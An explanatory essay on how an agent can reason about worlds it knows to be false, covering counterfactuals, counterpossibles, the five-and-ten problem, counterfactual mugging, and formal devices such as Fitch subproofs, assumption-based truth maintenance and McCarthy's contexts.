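# How an agent can reason about worlds it knows do not exist

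## What is it to reason about a world one knows does not exist?

An agent reasons about a world it knows does not exist when it temporarily treats a claim it knows to be false as true and works out what would then be the case. For example, someone who has missed a train might think through what would have happened if she had left home ten minutes earlier. Philosophers of language study the sentences that express such reasoning, logicians study which steps in it are sound, and psychologists study how people do it. Decision theorists study it because an agent that compares its options has to consider what would result from the ones it will not take.

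The standard example is a match that its owner never strikes. She can say, apparently correctly, that it would have lit if she had struck it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problems around such sentences in 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) still uses the match to introduce them.

A harder example comes from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that fast. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on problems whose solutions are easy to check and, as far as anyone can tell, very hard to find. If P were equal to NP, there would be fast methods for finding those solutions, and an attacker could in principle break the codes. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible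 Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that this conditional would seem just as good to people who had proved that P is not equal to NP. A codebreaker who has such a proof could still ask what she could read if P were equal to NP.

The last example is a program that has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where only money counts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this choice, the "five-and-ten problem", to show what goes wrong when an agent can reason about itself as part of its surroundings. Suppose the program has examined its own source code and worked out that it will take the five. To tell whether that is a good choice, it needs to know what would happen if it took the ten. Obviously it would get ten dollars, but the program is deterministic, so it has to reason about an action it has already worked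 out it will not take.

### Belief, supposition and worlds

On a common view, someone who believes a claim is disposed to use it as a premise. For example, a person who believes that it will rain infers that her washing will get wet and, if she cares about that, takes it in. Wimmer (2021) disputes that every belief comes with this disposition. The common view still helps show what is odd about supposing, because a person who supposes a claim also uses it as a premise, but without believing it.

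To suppose a claim is to take it as true for the sake of an inquiry, without believing it. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, treat supposing as a provisional change of belief in which the agent temporarily accepts the claim and adjusts her other opinions to fit. *A friendly amendment to the standard analysis of supposition* presents a similar view as the standard analysis, on which to suppose something is to reason for a time as one would if one believed it. Supposing something need not produce a belief, however. In *Thinking About Supposition*, a man called Bence supposes that it will rain tomorrow and then stops at once, without forming any new belief. A person can also suppose claims that she could hardly believe, such as "it is raining and I do not believe that it is raining". This may well be true of someone asleep in a windowless room, and she can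 consider it when she wakes, but nobody can sensibly hold it as a present belief.

A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, so every claim is either true or false in it. Philosophers use possible worlds to model what an agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes an agent as gaining knowledge by ruling worlds out, and as knowing whatever holds in all the worlds that remain. The match owner's imagined world contains much less than a possible world. It consists only of her supposition and what she infers from it, and doesn't specify what day of the week it is or who is in the next room. Many possible worlds therefore match what she imagines. She knows her supposition is false in the sense that she has already ruled out all of them.

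A conditional is an "if" sentence, whose "if" part is called the antecedent and whose "then" part is called the consequent. A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something one knows or believes to be false were true. Many philosophers use the word more loosely, for any conditional of the form "if it had been, it would have been", and some of those have true antecedents. For example, a doctor who says "If Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now" may be arguing that Jones took arsenic.

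The grammar does mark a real difference in what one supposes, though. Eva and colleagues adapt an old example about the Kennedy assassination. Someone who supposes that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, as if she had just learned it, concludes that somebody else did, because she still believes that somebody shot him. If she instead supposes that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, she concludes that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

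Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, illustrate the same contrast with numbers. Alice works in an office and gives a fire there a probability of 0.5 per cent. She then supposes that the fire alarm goes off. If she supposes this as though she had learned it, her probability for a fire rises to 3.2 per cent, since fires set off alarms. If she supposes it as though the alarm had gone off by a small miracle, independently of everything before it, her probability for a fire stays at 0.5 per cent. In both cases she gives an evacuation a probability of 98 per cent, because that depends only on the alarm. The small-miracle kind of supposing is the natural one for an agent that knows the claim to be false. If Alice can hear that the alarm is silent, it makes little sense to ask what she would conclude on learning that it is ringing,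 but she can still ask what her colleagues would do if it were.

### Not knowing, and knowing that it is false

A person who has not yet looked in the matchbox may say "if somebody struck the match, it lit", because for all she knows the world she describes is the actual one. After she has looked and found the match unused, that sentence sounds strange, and she has to say "if somebody had struck the match, it would have lit". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "if Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds wrong after "Bob never danced", but "if Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine.

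An agent can also be ignorant about mathematics. Before the codebreaker had her proof that P ≠ NP, P = NP might have been true for all she knew, although if her proof is right, it could never have been true. A claim can therefore be impossible even when an agent has not ruled it out. The proof changed nothing about P and NP, but the codebreaker is now exploring something she knows to be impossible rather than an open hypothesis.

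Known falsehoods differ in whether they could have been true. The claim that the owner struck the match is contingently false. The owner did not strike it but could have, and there are possible worlds very like the actual one in which the owner did. Claims that break only the laws of nature are usually considered contingently false too, since most philosophers think the laws could have been different. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* sets aside antecedents such as "If something had travelled faster than light" because they do not raise the same puzzle as antecedents that could not be true under any laws.

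Other claims are metaphysically impossible. "Water is hydrogen peroxide" contains no logical contradiction, and chemists had to discover that it is false. But many philosophers hold that water could not have been any other substance, so a world's rivers would not contain water if they were filled with hydrogen peroxide instead. On that view, the claim is not true in any possible world. Kocurek's example, "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist", is then a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true.

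A claim is logically or mathematically impossible if logic or mathematics refutes it. Examples are that it is both raining and not raining, that P equals NP (given a proof that it does not), and that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes squared the circle, as he thought he had. A counterpossible that supposes such a claim is a logical counterfactual. These are the hardest cases for an agent because the rules it would use to work out the consequences also refute the supposition.

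Whether "it takes the ten" is contingently false or logically impossible for the program depends on what the phrase means. If it describes the robot arm's movement, it is contingently false, because a cosmic ray could hit the hardware and send the arm to the other bill. But the program has to work out what would follow if its code ran correctly and yielded "ten". Kocurek reports a parallel from the philosopher David Vander Laan, in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', arithmetic would be consistent" seems false, even though a faulty computer might print anything, because people who consider the sentence assume that the computer works. On the same assumption, what a given piece of code yields is a mathematical fact, as fixed as the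 answer to a sum. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent sometimes has to reason about logical impossibilities, and that most existing accounts of counterfactuals are therefore of no use to it.

### Why the "if" of elementary logic fails

Introductory logic courses teach a conditional, the material conditional, which is false in only one case: when the antecedent is true and the consequent is false. In symbols, A → B means the same as "not A, or B". It works well in mathematics. Apply it to a match that nobody struck:

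- "If somebody struck it, it lit" is true, because nobody struck it.
- "If somebody struck it, it did not light" is true, because nobody struck it.

A material conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent, so an agent that knows the antecedent is false learns nothing from the conditional. If the program does not take the ten dollars, "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is as true as "if it takes the ten, it gets ten dollars". This is a problem for a program that is supposed to choose by comparing the two.

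Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out the most popular replacement in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds, the closest being those most like the actual world. This separates the two match sentences, because in the closest worlds where the owner strikes the match, it is still dry and the room still has oxygen, so it lights. It does not separate the codebreaker's sentences. There is no possible world where P equals NP, so it is vacuously true that she can read everyone's mail in all the closest such worlds, and also vacuously true that she cannot in all of them. Some philosophers respond by adding impossible worlds, ways things could not be, to the account.

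### How a contradiction proves anything

The trouble with impossible suppositions is not special to theories about worlds. It also comes up for an agent that simply writes down its supposition next to its beliefs and starts drawing conclusions. Say the match owner does this and forgets to take anything out:

1. She supposes: "I struck the match."
2. She still believes: "I did not strike the match."
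3. From line 1 she infers: "I struck the match, or scarlet is a shade of green." An "or" sentence is true as soon as one side is, so whoever has one side may add any other.
4. From lines 2 and 3 she infers: "Scarlet is a shade of green." Line 2 eliminates the first side, so the second has to hold.

Both steps are ordinary. People use the step to line 4 when they look for their keys (they are in the coat or in the car, they aren't in the coat, so they are in the car). The argument also works for subjects other than matches and colours. A implies "A or B", which together with not-A implies B, so any statement B follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this rule explosion.

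Soares and Fallenstein describe it as the principle that any consequence follows from a falsehood, which is slightly imprecise. "I struck the match" doesn't prove anything about scarlet by itself. The proof also needs its negation, line 2, so the match owner can easily avoid the conclusion by dropping that line while she supposes that she struck the match.

The codebreaker can try the same thing by crossing out "P is not equal to NP", but she has a proof of it, so she can derive it again from the axioms and rules she kept. To prevent that, she would have to give up one of the axioms or rules, and the supposition doesn't determine which. Similarly, the program can delete "I take the five", but it can derive the sentence again by tracing through its source code.

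People do seem to reason from impossible suppositions without accepting every conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impossible worlds uses the example of the law of excluded middle, by which either a statement or its negation is true. Someone who supposes that the law is false will probably conclude that intuitionistic logic, which does without it, would be preferable to classical logic. She will not conclude that scarlet would be a shade of green, although by explosion that would follow too.

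### What the agent has to do

An agent that wants to get something useful out of a supposition it knows to be false has five jobs.

1. **Mark the supposition.** The agent needs some way to tell "I struck the match", as a supposition, from the things it believes, and to put the same mark on whatever it infers with the supposition's help. When the mark fails, the result is leakage: a conclusion that held only under the supposition ends up among the beliefs, or a belief overrides the supposition.
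2. **Decide what else to give up.** The match owner has to drop "I did not strike it", and also "it never lit" and "the match head is unburnt". She keeps the oxygen and the dryness. Of these facts, only "I did not strike it" contradicts the supposition. A match that never lit and has an unburnt head is logically compatible with her striking it, just as the oxygen and the dryness are, so consistency alone will not do the sorting for her.
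3. **Infer.** For the match, ordinary logic and some physics will do. The codebreaker needs rules that take her from P = NP to broken codes and do not also take her to green scarlet.
4. **Weigh outcomes.** Often there is no single answer, only more and less likely ones, and an agent that is choosing needs to set a value on each. The usual formula for the probability of B given A divides by the probability of A. If the program is certain that it will not take the ten, that probability is zero.
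5. **Return.** At the end the agent drops the supposition, along with everything that depended on it, and keeps the conditional. The match owner may now believe that the match would have lit if she had struck it, but not that it lit. The codebreaker may come away with a better idea of what the internet's codes rely on, and she has no reason to stop using her bank's website.

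## Why consider what one knows to be false?

An agent could avoid all five jobs by reasoning only about what it believes. It should also consider what it knows to be false, mainly because it has to choose between options and will take only one of them.

### The argument from choice

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue from the simplest case, a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so to compare that action with any other, it has to describe a world where it does something it does not actually do. For example, a program choosing between two bills compares a world where it takes one with a world where it takes the other, and only one of those worlds will exist.

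This does not depend on determinism, since an agent that decides by tossing a coin also ends up with only one bill. The options only have to exclude each other, and the agent has to compare them. Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, use the example of crossing a road. A pedestrian thinks that she will get hit if she crosses in front of the car and that she will be safe if she waits. Once she has waited, her thought about crossing is a counterfactual. But while she was deciding, she was not reasoning about anything she knew to be false, because for all she knew she might do either.

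The stronger conclusion, that an agent has to reason about a world it already knows will not exist, also requires self-knowledge. The agent has to be able to work out its action before it has finished choosing. Determinism makes the case harder, because supposing that the agent acts differently contradicts its own code.

It is hard to keep an agent from knowing what it will do. In standard Bayesian models an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it knows what it will do. Real agents are not logically omniscient, but they can often predict their own actions anyway. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person choosing between ten dollars and five knows she will take the ten, and can easily say what would happen if she took the five. If she also considers what would have to be true of her to take the five, she may conclude something absurd, such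 as that she would have to be blind. This does her no harm, since she takes the ten anyway. But a formal agent can take the five, know that it will, and have absurd beliefs about the ten that keep it from changing its mind. Demski and Garrabrant think the case exposes a confusion about what the consequences of an action are, which arises even when the agent knows everything else and only has to pick the larger sum. This concerns them more than the possibility that future machines will make mistakes because they predict their own actions.

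An agent that stays slightly uncertain about what it will do can still misjudge its options. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that almost always takes the worse option and takes the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the options are $5 and $10, and a program that has been hit needs $20 of repairs. Given that it takes the $10, it has almost certainly been hit, so it expects to lose $10 overall, and the $5 looks better. The uncertainty makes the probabilities well defined, but they reflect what could cause the program to take the $10 rather than what it would gain by doing so, which is what it needs to know.

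People on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI where much of this debate has taken place, have also argued about determinism. One commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* (2018) objected that nobody knows whether the world is deterministic, and that if it is not, untaken options are real possibilities and not just gaps in someone's knowledge. Another replied with the example of the Game of Life, a simple deterministic grid world that can contain working computers, one of which could hold an exact compressed description of the whole grid, including itself. Anyone who wanted that computer to make good decisions would still have to specify how it should compare its options, whether or not our own universe is deterministic.

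### Paying because of a toss that went the other way

In the argument from choice, the agent considers the false world only to compare it with the true one. There is also an argument that an agent should sometimes give up real money because of a world it knows did not happen. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a perfectly honest predictor that can work out what an agent would do in situations that never arise. The predictor tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. The agent had no warning, so it could not commit to paying beforehand, and it will never meet the predictor again.

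Once the coin has landed, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. The comparison looks different for policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe:

| Policy | After tails | After heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies over single actions. An agent that chooses policies can still take the best action given what it has observed whenever doing so is the best policy, but an agent that chooses actions one observation at a time cannot always follow the best policy. Judged from before the observation, choosing policies is therefore never worse.

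Someone who refuses to pay will ask why the agent should judge the deal from any position other than its actual one. In the comments under Nesov's post, one reader argues that the coin has already landed, the deal will not repeat, and the $10,000 is gone whatever the agent does. Another asks the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads. The predictor would then say that it had been ready to hand over $10,000, but that the agent would have refused to pay after tails. The agent would wish it were the kind that pays, and to be that kind, it has to pay when the coin lands tails.

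LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* compares how different decision theories answer the problem. An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its action causes, so it refuses to pay. One that follows evidential decision theory counts what its action is evidence for, and it also refuses because it has already seen the coin. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays because it does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to. Opinion also shifts with the framing. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky's view is that most people say yes if the predictor is a regular part of the environment and often makes such offers. That doesn't settle the single case, because an agent that gets repeated offers can expect to earn its money back.

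The case against refusing is stronger in a symmetrical version of the offer. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead after either result, while one that ignores the toss that did not happen gets nothing. This shows that a general habit of ignoring such worlds can cost an agent money, though it does not prove that one should pay in Nesov's version, where the payer really is $100 poorer.

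The same problem arises without a predictor that has extraordinary powers, as in an equivalent card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. A player draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it. Her opponent, who is good at reasoning about her but cannot see her face, then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. Suppose she draws a low card. If she shows it, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her expected loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, *p* is always one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To follow this better policy, she has to give up 25 cents when she holds a low card, because of what would have happened if she had drawn a high one, which she knows she did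 not.

One commenter under Nesov's post proposed a second predictor, "No-mega", that pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay the first one. If the agent meets No-mega with probability *q* and the first predictor otherwise, a payer expects 4,950 × (1 − *q*) dollars and a refuser expects 10,000 × *q*. Paying is better as long as *q* is below about one third, so the best policy depends on what the agent thought it might encounter. This is awkward for an updateless agent because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, the updateless approach only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and a realistic agent keeps thinking of new ones.

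### When the coin is a digit of pi

The world where the coin lands heads is at least possible. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so the predictor asks for $100. It would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd. An agent that computes the digit finds that the world where it gets the $10,000 is mathematically impossible. But before computing the digit, the agent would have given odd and even the same probability, so the policy of paying had the same expected gain as with the coin, $4,950.

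The next digit is 5, so the agent gets the $10,000 only if the predictor concludes that it would have paid had the digit been even. The predictor can't learn this by running the agent's program unchanged, because the program would compute the digit and find it odd. So Nesov's predictor finds the step in the program that tests whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with "no", and runs the rest.

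A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even. For a coin toss there is an objective answer, since the predictor can tell the agent "tails" and see what it does. For the digit, the answer depends on where the predictor intervenes in the agent's program. Nesov replied that all of the program's information about the digit comes from one procedure, so there is a natural place to intervene. He admitted that making 1 an even number would be far harder, because so much else in an agent's reasoning depends on 1 being odd. His reply seems right, but it leaves the problem well defined only for programs that keep their arithmetic in one place.

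Another suggestion in the same discussion gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't require taking the impossible world seriously. If the predictor works by running edited copies of the agent, an agent that computes "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even or whether it is one of the copies. It should then act as if it did not know the digit, and pay. This argument concerns where the agent is, not what would be true if pi were different, and it gives no reason to pay if the agent can be sure it is not a copy.

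An updateless agent that gives the digit even odds in its prior will pay, but it is not obvious when it should stop paying. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) raises the concern that such an agent would have to keep paying even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. A reply to that post argues that the problem is not well defined once the agent checks the digit itself, because the agent could not have verified that an odd digit was even. Nesov leaned towards paying, but wrote that he had changed his mind a couple of times about what a human should do.

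### Nothing to gain for prediction

Historians and voters also reason about worlds that never existed, often to forecast rather than to choose. People who ask what would have happened if the American government had rescued Lehman Brothers in 2008 usually want to know what the next rescue would do. Di Tillio and colleagues modeled this practice and found that, in their model, it is useless to a perfect reasoner.

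In their model, each period of time has observable circumstances and an outcome. A state of the world is a complete history of all the periods, and a hypothesis is any set of such histories. For instance, "objects put in fire burn" is the set of all histories in which they do. The agent gives every hypothesis a weight before she sees anything, then discards hypotheses as her observations refute them. To predict the next outcome, she adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that imply each possible outcome and compares the totals.

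She can use the same weights for a history that did not happen. She takes the hypotheses that fit both what she has seen and the imagined history, and looks at what they imply about it. If she asks what would have happened if she had put her hand in a fire, she has plenty of well-tested hypotheses, and they all imply a burn. For Lehman Brothers, hypotheses on both sides have some support. If she asks what a world without gravity would be like, no hypothesis about it has ever been tested, so she has no basis for an answer. New evidence can also change her answers. If John studies for an exam and fails, she has more reason to think that he would have failed if he had gone to a party instead.

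In the model, a Bayesian agent is one that puts all its weight on single complete histories. It cannot answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, because no single history contains both what happened and what did not. Once the agent learns what happened, it has ruled out every history that could have informed its answer.

Suppose that an agent with broader hypotheses is certain of a counterfactual and adds it to her data as though she had observed it. The match owner is certain that her match would have lit, so she writes down "struck, lit" and crosses out every hypothesis that conflicts with this entry. Each hypothesis she crosses out must fit everything she has actually seen, apply to the imagined case, and allow that the match might not have lit. If any such hypothesis had positive weight, she would not have been certain. She therefore crosses out only hypotheses of weight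 zero, and all her predictions stay the same. Di Tillio and colleagues compare this to Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem in logic, by which anything one can prove with a lemma can also be proved without it. They expect a similar result, under reasonable assumptions, when the agent is only fairly sure of the counterfactual.

The result is about adding an imagined outcome to one's evidence, so it does not affect the argument from choice. The same paper treats working out the consequences of each available act as counterfactual reasoning that every decision needs. The result instead casts doubt on going over the rejected options afterwards to improve one's forecasts.

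Even there, the proof depends on an agent that has thought of every hypothesis at the outset and knows what each one implies, and nobody is like that. An economist who works through an imagined rescue of Lehman Brothers may notice a regularity that had never occurred to her, or find that a theory she trusted has a consequence she can't accept, and change the weights she gives her hypotheses. Proof by contradiction helps mathematicians for a similar reason, since they don't see all the consequences of their axioms at once. Di Tillio and colleagues think that counterfactuals may even be vital to a bounded agent for this reason. They also warn that people can fill in imagined outcomes using extra assumptions, as statisticians do with missing data. If those assumptions come from their politics, the imagined history will seem to confirm what they already thought.

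### Is deciding only finding out?

Some forum writers think that reasoning about worlds one knows to be false rests on a mistake about choice. *Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018) holds that physics leaves no room for an agent to change the world by deciding. In its view, an agent that seems to be making a decision is only learning which possible world is the actual one, like a passenger watching the landscape go by. The post proposes listing the possible worlds with their probabilities and payoffs and checking which kind of agent does best. If two agents are certain to reason alike, for example, the list contains no world in which they choose differently.

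The method can give sensible results. In one of the post's examples, an agent can take $1 or $100, but there is a small probability that a cosmic ray makes her take the amount she did not intend, after which she needs a $1,000 check-up. The post lists the outcomes of trying for each amount, and trying for the $100 is better on average if the chance of a strike is below one half. In the discussion below the post, its author also calls counterfactual mugging trivial, because an agent that does not pay lives in the world with more money.

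But the list for the cosmic ray problem includes worlds where the agent tries for the $1, and if she is going to try for the $100, none of those worlds is actual. Calling the decision a discovery does not remove them from the list. A commenter pressed this point for agents that know their own source code. If such an agent's code outputs "five", then "I am the type that takes the ten" is logically false, and how to list worlds where it is true is an open problem. The commenter added that the digit of pi problem would need a less informed version of the agent, one clever enough to analyse the offer but that never works out the digit. The author answered that the post proposed only a way of observing which worlds are better for whom, not a decision theory. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has to write the agent's program.

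Demski and Garrabrant consider a related suspicion, that there are no correct counterfactuals and agents just make them up. They allow that this may be true, but it would still not explain what intelligent agents do when they make decisions, since people reliably take the ten dollars and the formal agents may not.

Nesov, who invented the problem with the digit, later doubted the approach. In a comment on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, he guessed that logical counterfactuals are "a wrong thing to focus on in decision making", though they may help an agent coordinate with certain imperfect reasoners. He suggested that an agent should look for a proof that it wins, given that some decision open to it is provable, instead of trying to work out the consequences of each decision. The program with the two bills would presumably look for a proof that it gets ten dollars if "I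 take the ten" is provable, and take the ten if it found one. It would never need to work out what follows from an action it does not take.

Nesov conceded that this method distinguishes only winning from not winning, and that it is difficult to get from there back to choosing the best of many outcomes. The post's author raised a further problem using Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert whom a driver will take to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. To prove that he wins by paying, he needs to know what the driver predicts about someone who never pays. Otherwise he can't rule out that such a person also gets a lift and keeps his money.

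## How can an imagined world be kept apart from what the agent believes?

When an agent works out what would follow from an action it will not take, its conclusions can look just like its beliefs. The statement "The match lit" could describe something the agent saw or something it inferred after supposing that it struck the match. Logicians and computer scientists have developed several ways to record the difference. Psychologists have proposed that people have a similar mechanism, and that it already works in two-year-olds.

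### Subproofs

The oldest device comes from natural deduction, a style of formal proof that dates from 1934 and follows the way people reason from assumptions. The textbook chapter *Conditional Derivations* explains its central tool, the subproof, which is a proof inside another proof. The match owner can use one like this:

1. She believes: "If I struck the match, its head got hot."
2. She believes: "If its head got hot, it lit."
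3. She opens a subproof and supposes: "I struck the match."
4. From lines 1 and 3 she infers: "Its head got hot."
5. From lines 2 and 4 she infers: "It lit."
6. She closes the subproof and writes outside it: "If I struck the match, it lit."

In Frederic Fitch's 1952 notation, a vertical bar runs down the page beside lines 3 to 5. Once she closes the subproof, she may no longer use those lines and keeps only line 6. A line's position on the page therefore shows whether it depends on the supposition.

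The bar keeps conclusions inside a subproof, but ordinary natural deduction still lets her copy any earlier line into it, including her beliefs. She believes that the match did not light, so she can suppose that she struck it, copy in "it did not light", close the subproof, and conclude "if I struck the match, it did not light". Both of her conditionals are material conditionals, so an ordinary subproof cannot give her the counterfactual she wants.

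In 1970 Richmond Thomason published a Fitch-style system that restricts what may enter. In his system, a counterfactual supposition opens a "strict" subproof, and an outside line can get into it only by one of four copying rules. Ozcevik (2015), in *Conditional Sentences in Belief Revision Systems*, sets them out. With "A > B" for "if A had been the case, B would have been the case", they are:

- An agent that accepts A > B may copy B into a subproof that supposes A.
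- An agent that accepts that B is necessary may copy B into any strict subproof.
- An agent that denies A > B may copy "not B" into a subproof that supposes A.
- An agent that accepts A > B, B > A and B > C may copy C into a subproof that supposes A.

Here is the match again under these rules.

| Line | What the owner believes | What she has under the supposition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
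| 1 | I did not strike the match. | | memory |
| 2 | If I had struck it, it would have been dry. | | belief |
| 3 | If I had struck it, dry matches would still have lit on striking. | | belief |
| 4 | | I struck the match. | supposition |
| 5 | | It was dry. | copied from line 2 |
| 6 | | Dry matches light on striking. | copied from line 3 |
| 7 | | It lit. | lines 4 to 6 |
| 8 | If I had struck it, it would have lit. | | closing the subproof |

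None of the rules lets her copy line 1 into the imagined world. The first would require her to accept "if I had struck it, I would not have struck it", and the third would require her to deny "if I had struck it, I would have struck it", which is a truth of logic. She must also leave out "It did not light", unless she has some reason to think that it would not have lit even if she had struck it.

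The drawback is that she can't copy in the plain fact that the match is dry, although it is true and harmless. She needs line 2, which is itself a counterfactual. Thomason's rules derive new counterfactuals from old ones but don't specify where the first ones come from, so the problem of choosing what to carry over remains.

The steps for opening and closing a strict subproof look just like those for an ordinary one. "If I struck it, it lit" and "if I had struck it, it would have lit" differ only in the rules for what may be copied into the subproof. Ozcevik concludes more generally that the rules for introducing and using a conditional fix its meaning only together with these copying rules.

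Logicians disagree about the third rule. Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin. Someone may want to deny both that it would have landed heads if tossed and that it would have landed tails. The third rule lets her copy "not heads" and "not tails" into a subproof that supposes a toss, where they contradict her knowledge that a tossed coin lands heads or tails. She therefore has to accept one of the two counterfactuals. This fits Stalnaker's theory, for which Thomason built the system, because Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one closest world. Lewis allows ties for closest world, so a system for his logic has to drop the rule.

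Ozcevik argues that dropping it leaves two of Lewis's axioms without a proof, and adds two other copying rules to recover them. One concerns only suppositions that are true. The other helps the match owner, who accepts that the match would have lit if she had struck it, and also that she might have used her left hand. This rule lets her copy "it lit" into a subproof that supposes a left-handed strike, but not into one that supposes the match was wet when she struck it, because she denies that it might have been wet.

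None of this helps the codebreaker. She has proved that P is not equal to NP, so it is a necessary truth, and the second rule puts it into every strict subproof, including the one in which she supposes that P equals NP. That subproof then contains a contradiction, and everything follows by explosion. The second rule causes no such problem for the match, because no necessary truth contradicts the supposition that it is struck.

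A more recent system marks the supposition itself. Więckowski's *Counterfactual Assumptions and Counterfactual Implications* (2024) distinguishes three ways of assuming a statement, using a separate proof system that determines what counts as a fact. An agent may assume a statement as factual only if it has derived the statement there in a suitably direct way, and as counterfactual only if it has checked that it has not. The "independent" mode requires no check. Passing the counterfactual check does not mean the agent knows the statement is false, since it may never have looked into the question. The check would keep the match owner from treating a known fact as contrary to fact, but it would give the same result before and after she looked in the matchbox.

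### Labels that list assumptions

A subproof is an awkward way to hold an imagined world, because the agent has to close it before using the result. The program that chooses between five and ten dollars would do better with both worlds open at once, so it can compare them. A subproof also treats every line in it as depending on the supposition, even if the agent derived that line without it.

Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox, built a system that avoids both problems. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) divides a reasoning program into a problem solver, which draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system, which records them. The truth maintenance system does not use the content of the statements. It uses only reports such as "this one follows from those two" to work out which sets of assumptions are enough to derive each statement. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions an environment,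 and the list of environments attached to a statement its label.

Suppose the match owner enters two assumptions, L for "I left the match alone" and S for "I struck it". She also enters "the match is dry" as a premise, meaning that it holds under no assumptions at all. She then reports that an untouched match has an unburnt head, and that a dry match lights if someone strikes it. The system gives her four statements these labels:

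| Statement | What it follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I left the match alone. | assumption L | {L} |
| Its head is unburnt. | "I left the match alone" | {L} |
| I struck the match. | assumption S | {S} |
| It lit. | "I struck the match" and "it is dry" | {S} |

Now suppose that she uses the old argument from a contradiction to derive "scarlet is a shade of green" from "I left it alone" and "I struck it". That conclusion depends on both assumptions, so its label is {L, S}. Finally she reports that a match can't both have an unburnt head and have lit. The system combines the labels of those two statements, gets {L, S}, and records it as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot hold together. It then removes {L, S} from every label. The statement about scarlet now has an empty label, so it holds in no consistent world. The other four statements keep their labels.

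She now has two incompatible worlds in a single database. One contains "I left it alone" and "its head is unburnt", and the other contains "I struck it" and "it lit". The dryness of the match belongs to both because its label contains no assumptions, so she needed to enter it only once. The example follows one by de Kleer that uses letters instead of sentences. In his example, too, a late contradiction splits one set of statements into two and removes only the conclusion that depended on both halves.

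The system checks whether a statement holds in a world by looking for an environment in the statement's label that is a subset of the world's assumptions. "It lit" has the label {S}, so it also holds in the world where she struck the match and used her left hand. This is much quicker than writing out each world in full, since *n* assumptions allow up to 2*ⁿ* worlds, which is more than a million for twenty assumptions.

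Earlier truth maintenance systems marked each statement as believed or not believed, and they had to keep the believed ones consistent. De Kleer traces this requirement partly to explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement. But he argues that few actual programs would deduce everything if a contradiction were left in place, and that statements it does not affect remain useful. Programmers insisted on one consistent state mainly because finding out which statements a contradiction affected took a lot of computation. With labels, it takes little. The older systems also made it hard to compare two solutions, because only one could be believed at a time, and they had no direct way to return to an earlier state.

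A label lists the assumptions a statement rests on, but it doesn't show which assumptions the agent believes, and the system treats {L} and {S} exactly alike. To keep the imagined world, the owner has to enter even what she is sure of, "I left the match alone", as an assumption she could do without, and keep a separate note that L is the one she believes. If she entered that belief as a premise instead, like the dryness, S would contradict a premise, {S} would become a nogood, and "it lit" would hold nowhere. The codebreaker would likewise have to enter the axioms behind her proof as assumptions, and the labels would not show her which of them to leave out.

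### Contexts

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted programs to be able to reason about imagined worlds as well as inside them. His *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) treats a context as an object that a logical language can name and describe, like a person or a number. The basic formula, ist(*c*, *p*), means that the statement *p* is true in the context *c*. *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)* (McCarthy and Buvac, 1997) adds an expression for the value that a term has in a context. If a box holds twenty unused matches, the value of "the number of unused matches" is twenty in the actual context and nineteen in a context where the owner struck one.

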